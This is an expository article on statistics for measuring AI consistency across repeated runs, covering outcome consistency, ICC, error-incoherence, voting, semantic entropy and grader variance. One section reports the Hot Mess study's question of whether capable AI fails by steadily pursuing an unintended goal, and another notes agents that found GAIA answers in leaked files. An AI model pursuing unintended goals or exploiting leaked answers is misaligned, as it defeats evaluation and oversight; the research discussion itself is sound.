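The split distinguishes all three systems, which neither accuracy nor agreement does alone. It requires the actual answers, not just right-or-wrong marks. GPT-5.5 was wrong on every run in 19.6% of the hospital cases, but in 6.1% its wrong verdict changed between runs.

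Accuracy limits how inconsistent a system can be. Suppose a system runs five times on each item and 95% of all runs are correct. Even if every wrong run fell on a different item, only 25% of the items would contain one. All five runs would therefore agree on at least 75% of the items.

### Outcome consistency and its floor

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton team behind the measures of agents' action sequences described earlier, propose a single score called outcome consistency. For an item with success rate *p*, it is

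(2*p* − 1)²,

and the score for a test is the average over its items. An item scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Systems A and C therefore score 1. System B has a success rate of 0.6 on every item, so it scores 0.2², or 0.04.

The quantity (2*p* − 1)² is pairwise agreement on a different scale. If a run has one of two possible results with probability *p*, two independent runs have the same result with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2*p* − 1)², so a coin flip scores 0 instead of 50%.

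The score ignores whether the steady result is a success or a failure, but it still depends on accuracy. Let *m* be accuracy and *B* the variance of the success rates between items. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of 2*p* − 1 is 2*m* − 1 and its variance is 4*B*, so

outcome consistency = (2*m* − 1)² + 4*B*.

Since *B* can't be negative, the first term is a floor.

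| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

A system with an independent 95% chance of success on every item varies as much as its accuracy allows, yet it scores 0.81 for consistency. A system that has a 50% chance of success on a quarter of the items and always gets the same result on each of the others scores only 0.75. The lowest possible score for a system with 5% accuracy is also 0.81, because it has just as little room to vary as one with 95% accuracy.

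An obvious remedy is to rescale the score so that the floor becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1:

(outcome consistency − (2*m* − 1)²) / (1 − (2*m* − 1)²) = 4*B* / (4*m*(1 − *m*)) = *B* / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

Since *m*(1 − *m*) is the total variance, the result is the ICC. Removing accuracy from the score thus brings back the ICC, together with its weakness when items hardly differ. The rescaled score is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0/0 for C. (B's earlier value of −0.25 came from a formula that allows for the small number of runs. This version treats the observed success rates as exact.)

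Using few runs also inflates the outcome consistency score. The observed success rate varies by chance around the true rate *p*, which adds 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* to the expected score over *k* runs. A system that flips a coin on every item should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average. A tester can remove this bias by calculating (*k* × score − 1) / (*k* − 1), which turns 0.2 into 0.

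### The correction to the preprint

The first version of the Princeton paper, from February 2026, used a different formula. It divided the variance of an item's runs by *p*(1 − *p*), the largest variance possible at a success rate of *p*, and subtracted the result from 1. But right-or-wrong scores with that success rate always have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the division cancels out the variation that the formula was meant to measure.

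The preprint also used the sample variance, which is larger by a factor of *k*/(*k* − 1). With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every item with mixed results, so the consistency was −0.25, which the software raised to 0. An item with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. The score was meant to be smooth, but it was just the share of items on which every run had the same result.

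Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, credits four readers with spotting the mistake and attributes it to the sample variance. That explanation is incomplete. Using the ordinary variance alone would have made the ratio 1, and every mixed item would still have scored 0. The smooth scale appears only if the formula also divides by 0.25, the largest variance that any right-or-wrong item can have:

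1 − *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.25 = (2*p* − 1)².

The final paper still describes outcome consistency as normalised by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, and so as separate from capability, but the corrected formula uses the same maximum at every accuracy. Dividing the average within-item variance by *m*(1 − *m*), the maximum for the whole test, would have matched the description and produced the ICC.

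### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

For the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted GAIA's questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The temperature was set to zero for models that allowed it.

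Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability here is an average that covers several kinds of consistency, how well agents cope with faults and rewording, and how well their stated confidence predicts success.

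The leaderboard on Princeton's website lists accuracy and outcome consistency across the two benchmarks. Here are five of the 15 agents, with the floor and the rescaled score calculated from those figures:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Floor at that accuracy | Rescaled from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
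| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The least accurate agent had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, largely because it failed often. On the rescaled score, it drops to near the bottom. The agent with 79.0% accuracy ranks at the top on both scores, so accuracy doesn't explain its whole lead. All of these scores are somewhat too high because each item had only five runs. For example, correcting for this lowers the score of 0.55 to 0.44.

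The floor also complicates comparisons over time. If a series of models kept an ICC of 0.65 while their accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then to 80%, their outcome consistency would fall from 0.78 to 0.65 and then return to 0.78. A flat or falling trend can therefore depend on whether the models started above or below 50% accuracy. The finding that reliability lags accuracy still holds, since two runs of the 80% model would agree no more often than two runs of the 20% model. But this effect is a reason to check the ICC or the success rates of individual items before concluding that developers have neglected consistency.

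The same caution applies to the study's observation that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Smaller models may also appear consistent because they fail the same tasks every time, an explanation the researchers offer for models whose consistency rises on GAIA's harder questions.

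The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test. One file contained the answer to the task, file paths included the benchmark's name, and several websites hosted copies of the questions and answers. The final version closes these routes. Otherwise, an agent that found the answer in some runs but not others would have looked erratic for reasons largely unrelated to its ability.

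### The objection that consistency is redundant

A system that is always right is also always consistent, so a developer might argue that improving accuracy will also improve consistency, with no need to measure it separately. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection and compare it to one about fairness: a classifier that never makes a mistake can't make more mistakes about one group of people than another.

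They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. The best agent in their study was 80% accurate, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate systems can still differ as A and B do. Engineers can identify and then fix or block a set of failures that stays the same from run to run, but not one that changes every time.

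Because of the floor, the objection seems to become stronger well before accuracy is perfect. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency can only lie between 0.96 and 1, so a buyer learns little from it beyond what accuracy already shows. The prospect of harder benchmarks is also a weak reply to someone with an easy job to automate, who has no reason to care about tasks the system will never be given.

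But systems whose scores fall in a narrow range can still differ greatly in practice. Suppose two systems are both 99% accurate. The first always fails on the same 1% of tasks, and the second has an independent 1% chance of failing on any run. A company picks one task at random and runs it every day for 100 days. With the first system, it has a 99% chance of never seeing a failure. With the second, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So consistency is worth measuring even at high accuracy, though pass^k for a realistic number of runs would show the difference much more clearly than outcome consistency.

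### Splitting error into bias and variance

Another approach looks only at a system's errors and asks how many of them are steady. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, take it up because of a question about AI safety. When a very capable system fails, will it be consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or will it be acting in ways that serve no goal at all? They use a standard result from statistics:

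error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the average output's distance from the target, as in the ISO standard, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the errors are the same on every run and 1 if the average output is exactly right.

The split is easy to derive for right-or-wrong scores. The target is 1 and the average score is *p*, so the bias is 1 − *p*. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), as before. Adding the two parts gives

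(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*,

which is the failure rate. Error-incoherence on a single item is then

*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

An item's error-incoherence is its variance divided by its error. This equals the item's success rate, unless the system never fails on the item, in which case the error is zero and the ratio is undefined. For a whole test, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. System A has no variance and an average error of 0.4, so its error-incoherence is 0. System B has a variance of 0.24 and an error of 0.4, which gives 0.6. System C has only steady errors, so it also scores 0.

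The average within-item variance is *m*(1 − *m*)(1 − ICC), and the average error is 1 − *m*. Dividing the first by the second shows that error-incoherence is accuracy multiplied by 1 − ICC. Pairwise agreement and outcome consistency also depend only on accuracy and the ICC:

| Measure | Formula for right-or-wrong scores | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two runs | 1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − ICC) | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
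| Outcome consistency | 1 − 4*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − ICC) | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Error-incoherence | *m*(1 − ICC) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

For right-or-wrong scores, the rest can be calculated from the accuracy and the ICC, so reporting all of them adds no information. The ICC is undefined for C, but the within-item variance is zero, which determines all three values.

Error-incoherence can mislead readers who expect it to measure consistency. If one system has an independent 10% chance of success on every item and another has a 90% chance, two runs agree 82% of the time for both systems. Yet their error-incoherence is 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, because the first system usually fails, while the second system's errors are departures from its usual behavior. This is a sensible description of the errors, but it makes the more accurate system look far less coherent.

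### The version for answer probabilities

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues ask most of the models for a probability for every option, so that the score can reflect uncertainty and not only whether an answer is right or wrong. The error of a run is −ln *f*, where *f* is the probability given to the correct option. The error is 0 when *f* is 1 and grows without limit as *f* approaches 0.

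The average needs some care. For each option, the researchers take the geometric mean of its probabilities over the runs. They then divide by *Z*, the sum of these means over all options, so that the averaged probabilities add up to 1. If *f̄* is the averaged probability of the correct option, the two parts of the error are

bias² = −ln *f̄*,

variance = the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the averaged probabilities to those of each run.

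The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With this kind of average, the variance simplifies to −ln *Z*.

Suppose a question has two options. One run gives the correct option a probability of 0.8, and another gives it 0.2. The geometric mean is 0.4 for both options, so *Z* is 0.8 and *f̄* is 0.5. The bias term is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the variance is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. They add up to 0.92, which matches the average error of the two runs. The error-incoherence is 0.24. If the tester instead marked the first run right and the second wrong, the success rate and hence the error-incoherence would be 0.5. Values from the two versions aren't directly comparable, although the researchers report similar patterns with both kinds of scoring.

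Recording which option each run picked also reveals variation that right-or-wrong marks miss. If a system never picks the correct option but spreads its answers evenly over three wrong ones, its error-incoherence is 0 when calculated from right-or-wrong marks, but one third when calculated from the chosen options using squared distances.

### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, each sample's prompt also contained a different random set of solved examples, so the variance on those benchmarks includes the effect of changing the prompt.

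The main finding is that errors become more incoherent as models reason for longer or take more actions. The researchers first sorted questions by average reasoning length, and error-incoherence rose from the shortest group to the longest. But long reasoning tends to go with hard questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

A second comparison avoids much of this problem. For each question, the researchers split the runs at the median amount of reasoning. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with more reasoning, although accuracy was similar in both. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions. The arithmetic link between accuracy and error-incoherence is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

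This doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model may write more in a particular run because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging the probabilities from several runs of o4-mini had a clearer benefit. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same.

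The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a function. Larger models got closer to the target, and their bias fell much faster than their variance.

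Error-incoherence can therefore rise while outputs become steadier. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though variance halves.

### Criticism of the Hot Mess study

The paper concludes that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In an accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues write that incoherence increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. Several writers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, objected.

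In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that *The Hot Mess of AI* shifts between a technical definition of "incoherence" and the word's ordinary meaning. A comment under the post adds that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently. The right-or-wrong case supports this complaint, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that item, yet few people would call it incoherent. The abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR uses "incoherence", while another version of the paper uses "error-incoherence", which is harder to misread.

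*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion, focusing on the one that groups questions by reasoning length. The comparison of longer and shorter runs of the same question is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim about length and variability, not one about how future systems will fail. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the empirical finding but argues that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

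RobertM also argues that the results could not justify conclusions about future alignment even if they had pointed the other way. The paper's stated limitations give this some support. Its authors believe their tasks involved no meaningful gap between what the developers wanted and what the training rewarded, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where such a gap exists. A model that repeatedly picks the same wrong option on a science question is biased in the statistical sense, but that is poor evidence about whether it would pursue a harmful goal.

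Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, argued in the discussion that simple, measurable definitions and trends across models are among the best available predictors of how superintelligent systems will behave, and better than thought experiments. One critic asked whether the high incoherence of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this "does seem like a much better position to be in". He is probably right, but mainly because the model's total error is so small. A model with a variance of 0.1 and a bias of 0.0001 would also have an error-incoherence of almost 1, but about a hundred times as much error.

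## Whether agreement between runs is a sign of correctness

The scores in the previous section all need an answer key. Someone who asks a system a new question has no key, so they may ask it several times and trust the answer that recurs. That answer is probably right if the question has only one right answer, so that all correct runs agree, and if the incorrect runs give many different answers.

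For a single item, the strength of this argument is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the success rate and *c* the probability that two wrong runs give the same wrong answer. Two independent runs are both right with probability *p*², and both wrong in the same way with probability (1 − *p*)²*c*. If they match, the chance that they are right is

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²*c*).

| Wrong answers | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 |
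|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter widely (*c* = 0.1) | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Spread evenly over three options (*c* = ⅓) | 57% | 87% | 98% |
| Always the same (*c* = 1) | 31% | 69% | 94% |

In the bottom left cell, a matching pair is less likely to be right than a single run.

### When wrong answers don't scatter

The fewer possible answers a question has, the less wrong runs can differ from each other. Two wrong runs always match on a true-or-false question, and they match at least a third of the time on a question with four options.

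Errors can also coincide because a model has learned a common misconception. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, found a likely example. They gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 993 practice questions about Scrum, a set of rules for organising software teams. Each model answered every question five times under each of three prompts. For any one model and prompt, accuracy varied by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs, but the models still made errors. Their best average scores were 97.5% for Gemini, 92.4% for GPT-5 mini and 90.7% for DeepSeek.

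A model's total score can stay steady while it misses different questions each time, as with System B. But all three models got some of the same questions wrong. One asked whether the Product Owner, who manages the list of work to be done, is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. The models answered "true", even when prompted to rely on the official guide. The answer key lists "false" because the guide gives that job to the whole team. Vilar and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the popular view from years of blogs, forums and courses. That is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the training data.

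Another question was ambiguous and may not have had one right answer. It asked where a team records the most impactful improvements it has identified. All three models chose the work list for the team's next short work period, while the answer key gave the overall list of work for the product. A sentence in the guide supports the models' choice, so their agreement against the key may be due more to the question's ambiguity than to a shared error.

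### Voting over several runs

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned the argument into a method they called self-consistency. The model works through a question several times, and a program ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Despite its name, the method chooses an answer and does not measure consistency. With 40 runs per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten runs. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of runs that gave the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and proposed treating low agreement as a warning.

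Voting over the five runs in the earlier tables leaves System A at 60%, because its two failing items get the same wrong answer every time. System C stays at zero. System B rises from 60% to 100%, because on each item three of its five runs are right.

B's result is partly luck. If its true success rate is 0.6 on every item and its wrong runs all give the same answer, the right answer is the most common one only when at least three of five new runs are right, which happens 68% of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, two right runs are enough, and the probability rises to at least 91%.

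Majority voting across runs removes variance but leaves bias. If a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes a right answer less likely, and with enough votes failure is almost certain. For example, if each run is right 40% of the time and every wrong run gives the same answer, a vote of five runs is right only 32% of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of hard science questions for one model and 66% for another.

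When a model is already right almost every time, voting can correct few errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared single answers with a vote over five answers on 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam.

| Model | Single answer | Vote of five | Errors fixed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
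| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |

The paper concludes that the models' errors are deterministic, with the same wrong answer typically appearing in all five runs, but its counts don't support this for GPT-5. GPT-5's accuracy of 97.3% means it made 28 errors, and voting fixed 18 of them. On the paper's other test, which had 77 questions, voting changed nothing for GPT-5 or Gemini, so the conclusion fits better there.

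GPT-5's five answers all agreed on about 962 of the 1,037 questions (92.8%). Since voting left only ten errors, at most ten of those unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement was a very good sign of correctness here, but mainly because GPT-5 was nearly always right anyway.

### Semantic entropy

Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as a number or a letter. Semantic entropy applies the same idea to free text, and measures how widely the answers spread instead of picking a winner. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps. They sample several answers to a question, normally ten. They then group the answers that imply each other, as described earlier. Finally, they compute the entropy of the groups,

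*H* = −Σ *P*(*g*) log *P*(*g*),

where *P*(*g*) is the probability of group *g*. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the outputs in each group. A simpler version uses the share of outputs in each group, so it also works with closed models, and it performs about as well.

In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answers a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three answers have 0.2 each, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. With five answers, entropy can range from 0 bits if all are identical to 2.32 bits if all are different.

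Each of System B's items has three right runs and two wrong ones, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits if the wrong answers match. Each of System A's items has an entropy of 0. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore flag none of A's items, including the two that A gets wrong in every run. It would flag all of B's items, although a majority vote gets them all right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. They measured how well each method detected wrong answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording as uncertainty.

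Semantic entropy is designed to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time, for instance because its training data contained a common mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares a model's possible answers only with each other, so a wrong answer looks reliable if the model gives it consistently.

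Althoubi reports that in 2025 Tan and colleagues found semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46 on errors that did not. The 0.46 follows largely from the definition, because Tan and colleagues put an error in the second group only if all 15 samples had the same meaning. Such an error has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can have a lower one. The number of such errors matters more to a user.

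### Repeated answers on multiple-choice tests

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) answer that question for 26 open models in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. The paper is the conference version of their earlier study of small models and again counts an answer as consistent if at least nine of ten repetitions match. They reason that a guesser would need a success rate of about 99% to reach nine out of ten reliably.

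The next table splits the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux into four groups. A question with inconsistent answers counts as right if the correct option was the most common answer or tied for most common.

| Model | Temperature | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong | Accuracy when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 7% | 14% | 73% |
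| | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 21% | 29% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 84% |
| | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 1% | 1% | 81% |
| | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 2% | 4% | 83% |

Agreement between runs is a useful sign of correctness for the small Llama at a temperature of 1.0, where consistent answers were right 86% of the time and inconsistent ones only about 42%. It is almost useless for the large Llama at 0.3. Because that model was consistent on 98% of questions, including nearly all of those it got wrong, its accuracy on consistent answers was 81%, about the same as its accuracy overall.

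Raising the temperature makes agreement between runs a stronger sign of correctness, because agreement is harder to reach, but fewer questions get consistent answers. For the small Llama model, consistent wrong answers fell from 22% to 7% of all questions, and consistent right answers fell from 58% to 43%.

This trade-off did not carry over well to MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions with five options each. At a temperature of 0.3, BioMistral-7B, a model trained further on medical text, answered 75% of the questions consistently, but only 34% of those answers were right. About 46% of its inconsistent answers were right, although the generous rule for ties may account for some of the difference. At a temperature of 0.7, the accuracy of its consistent answers fell to 20%.

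In the longer version of their study, Pinhanez and colleagues say they cut most outputs off after three tokens, so the models had to pick a letter without reasoning first. Most current models would reason before answering.

### Repeated errors in stronger models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used many more repetitions, with 50 runs per question. Members of a graduate course collected 265,000 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice with four options, and from the AIME mathematics competition, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The table shows the share of majority answers that were wrong on GPQA. The last column is calculated from the others.

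| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, at least 80% agreement | Wrong, less agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% | 65% |

The largest model's answers agreed most across runs, yet its high-agreement answers were wrong nearly half of the time, almost as often as its answers overall. Agreement was more useful as a sign of correctness for the mini model with reasoning. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was positive in every setting but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA in all six comparisons, which would be expected if wrong answers scatter more among AIME's thousand possible answers. Ding also shuffled the GPQA options and found that part of the agreement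 came from a bias toward certain positions.

The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent but no more accurate. In a smaller check, three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, were similarly overconfident.

None of the GPT-4.1 models is a reasoning model, and reasoning changes both sides of the argument. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without long reasoning using the same parameters. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times. For each question with at least two wrong runs, Althoubi estimated the chance that two wrong runs gave the same answer, which is *c* in the formula above.

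| Benchmark, 32-billion-parameter model | *c* without reasoning | *c* with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (open answers) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised *c* in all ten model-benchmark pairs. When Althoubi kept only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it, *c* was still higher with reasoning in all nine pairs that had enough data, so the increase isn't just because reasoning leaves only the hardest questions wrong. Even with ten options, two wrong answers usually matched.

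But reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of questions that fewer than half of the runs answered correctly fell from 37% to 14%. A repeated answer from a reasoning model may well be more trustworthy overall, because *p* has risen too. If it is wrong, however, asking again is less likely to reveal the mistake.

For more recent commercial models, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave consistent but wrong answers at rates of 4.9% for GPT-5.5 and 5.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates depend heavily on question difficulty, and were roughly three to four times as high on CliniCARE-Bench's hospital cases.

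### Evidence from outside the repeated runs

Repeated runs can't expose an error that a model makes every time, so researchers have looked for other signals, such as disagreement between different models. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) pools the answers of several models before computing semantic entropy. If two models each give the same answer on every run, but their answers differ from each other, each model has an entropy of 0, while the pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit.

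How well pooling works depends on which models are combined. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), agreement among 100 runs of Qwen2.5-7B predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.65. Agreement with single answers from two large models of other families reached 0.77, at about 1/22 of the cost. A typical pair of models reached only 0.67, which was not a significant improvement. Pooling also fails when the models share a mistake, as all three did on the Scrum question about stakeholders. Ding found that the two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

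Rewording the question is another option. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took factual questions that two small open models had answered wrongly and tried about ten rewordings of each, along with different instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one version produced the right answer. Another 36% stayed confidently wrong throughout. (Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors confabulations, which is the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' usage.)

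When some of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of questions on which it stayed confidently wrong fell from 36% to 4%. This seems to be an easy way to expose errors that persist across runs. However, a question left the confidently wrong group if even one of its many versions produced an expression of doubt, so a user who asked once might still have received a confident mistake. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

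A third approach is to read the model's internal calculations. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these calculations to train small classifiers, called probes, to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes did far better than semantic entropy on questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, but only about as well on ordinary questions. They are also hard to reuse, because a probe trained on one set of questions did little better than chance on others. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

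### Deciding which outputs to check

Disagreement between runs is firmer evidence than agreement. If a question has one right answer and two runs differ, at least one of them must be wrong. A team with limited time can therefore start by checking the items on which runs disagree.

Checking only the questions with inconsistent answers catches more errors when more of the errors vary between runs. At a temperature of 1.0, the small Llama in Pinhanez and colleagues' study was inconsistent on half of the MMLU-Redux questions, and checking that half would catch about 29 of every 36 wrong majority answers. The large Llama was inconsistent on only 6% of questions. Checking those would take much less work but catch only about 4 of every 20 wrong answers, because the model gave the other 16 consistently.

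*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer's forum post, reports a more optimistic result. The engineer asked four models for the total playing time in a season of each of eight sports leagues, with five repeats each time. Stability, defined as 1 minus the standard deviation divided by the mean, tracked average accuracy closely, with an *R*² of 0.94 over 64 sets of answers.

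That fit is partly arithmetic, because most answers were nearly right and a single bad one in a set of five lowered both the average accuracy and the stability. If four answers are exact and the fifth is 30% too low, accuracy is 94% and stability is 86%. The largest exceptions to the fit came from the two most obscure leagues, where some models' answers were consistently too high. The engineer suggests first asking a model a simple, checkable question about the topic with web search turned off, and not trusting it on that topic if it can't answer.

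Such a screening question can reveal that a model knows little about a topic, but neither it nor agreement between runs can prove that an answer is correct. At most about 1% of GPT-5's unanimous answers on the law school exam were wrong, but on the medical exam 66% of BioMistral's consistent answers were wrong at a temperature of 0.3, and 80% at 0.7. To find the error rate of agreed answers on their own task, users have to check a random sample of them against an independent source.

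## Open-ended tasks, varying graders and wanted variety

Essays, summaries and advice rarely have a single right answer, so a grader has to judge how good each one is. The same grader may give the same essay 63 one day and 67 the next, so when repeated outputs get different grades, part of the spread comes from the outputs and part from the grader.

### Separating the grader from the system

Suppose a system writes five essays from the same instruction. A grader marks each one out of 100, then marks all five again a week later without looking at the first marks.

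| Essay | First mark | Second mark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 67 | 65 |
| 2 | 69 | 65 | 67 |
| 3 | 68 | 74 | 71 |
| 4 | 75 | 71 | 73 |
| 5 | 72 | 76 | 74 |

A tester with only the first marks would find a variance of 20.3, or a standard deviation of 4.5 marks, and might blame the system for all of it. But the second marks for the same essays differ from the first by 4 to 6.

The mean squares behind the one-way ICC can separate the two sources, with essays in place of items and marks in place of runs. The mean square within essays is 10, which estimates the grader's own variance. The mean square between essays is 30. Subtracting 10 and dividing by the two marks per essay leaves 10 for the real differences between essays. Half of the apparent inconsistency therefore belongs to the grader. Even if the system had written the same essay five times, this grader's marks would have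 had a standard deviation of about 3.2. (Five essays are too few for a precise estimate, so a real study would pool the results from many items.)

An inconsistent grader also lowers the system's ICC. Suppose the between-item variance is 30, and the system and the grader each add a variance of 10. With one mark per essay, the ICC is 30 / (30 + 10 + 10), or 0.6. With a perfectly consistent grader, it would be 30 / 40, or 0.75. Switching to a more consistent grader would therefore raise the ICC even if the system stayed the same.

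### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends this calculation to several sources of variation at once. The usual design takes several outputs for each item and has several graders mark every output. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item + output within item + grader + residual.

Each of the last four terms has its own variance.

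| Component | Why scores vary | What reduces its effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Item (*B*) | some tasks are harder | more items |
| Output within item (*O*) | some runs turn out better | more items or more outputs |
| Grader (*G*) | some graders are stricter | more graders |
| Residual (*R*) | a grader's standards drift, or suit some outputs better than others | more marks of any kind |

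With *n* items, *m* outputs per item and *g* graders from a large pool, the variance of the average score is

*B*/*n* + *O*/(*nm*) + *G*/*g* + *R*/(*nmg*).

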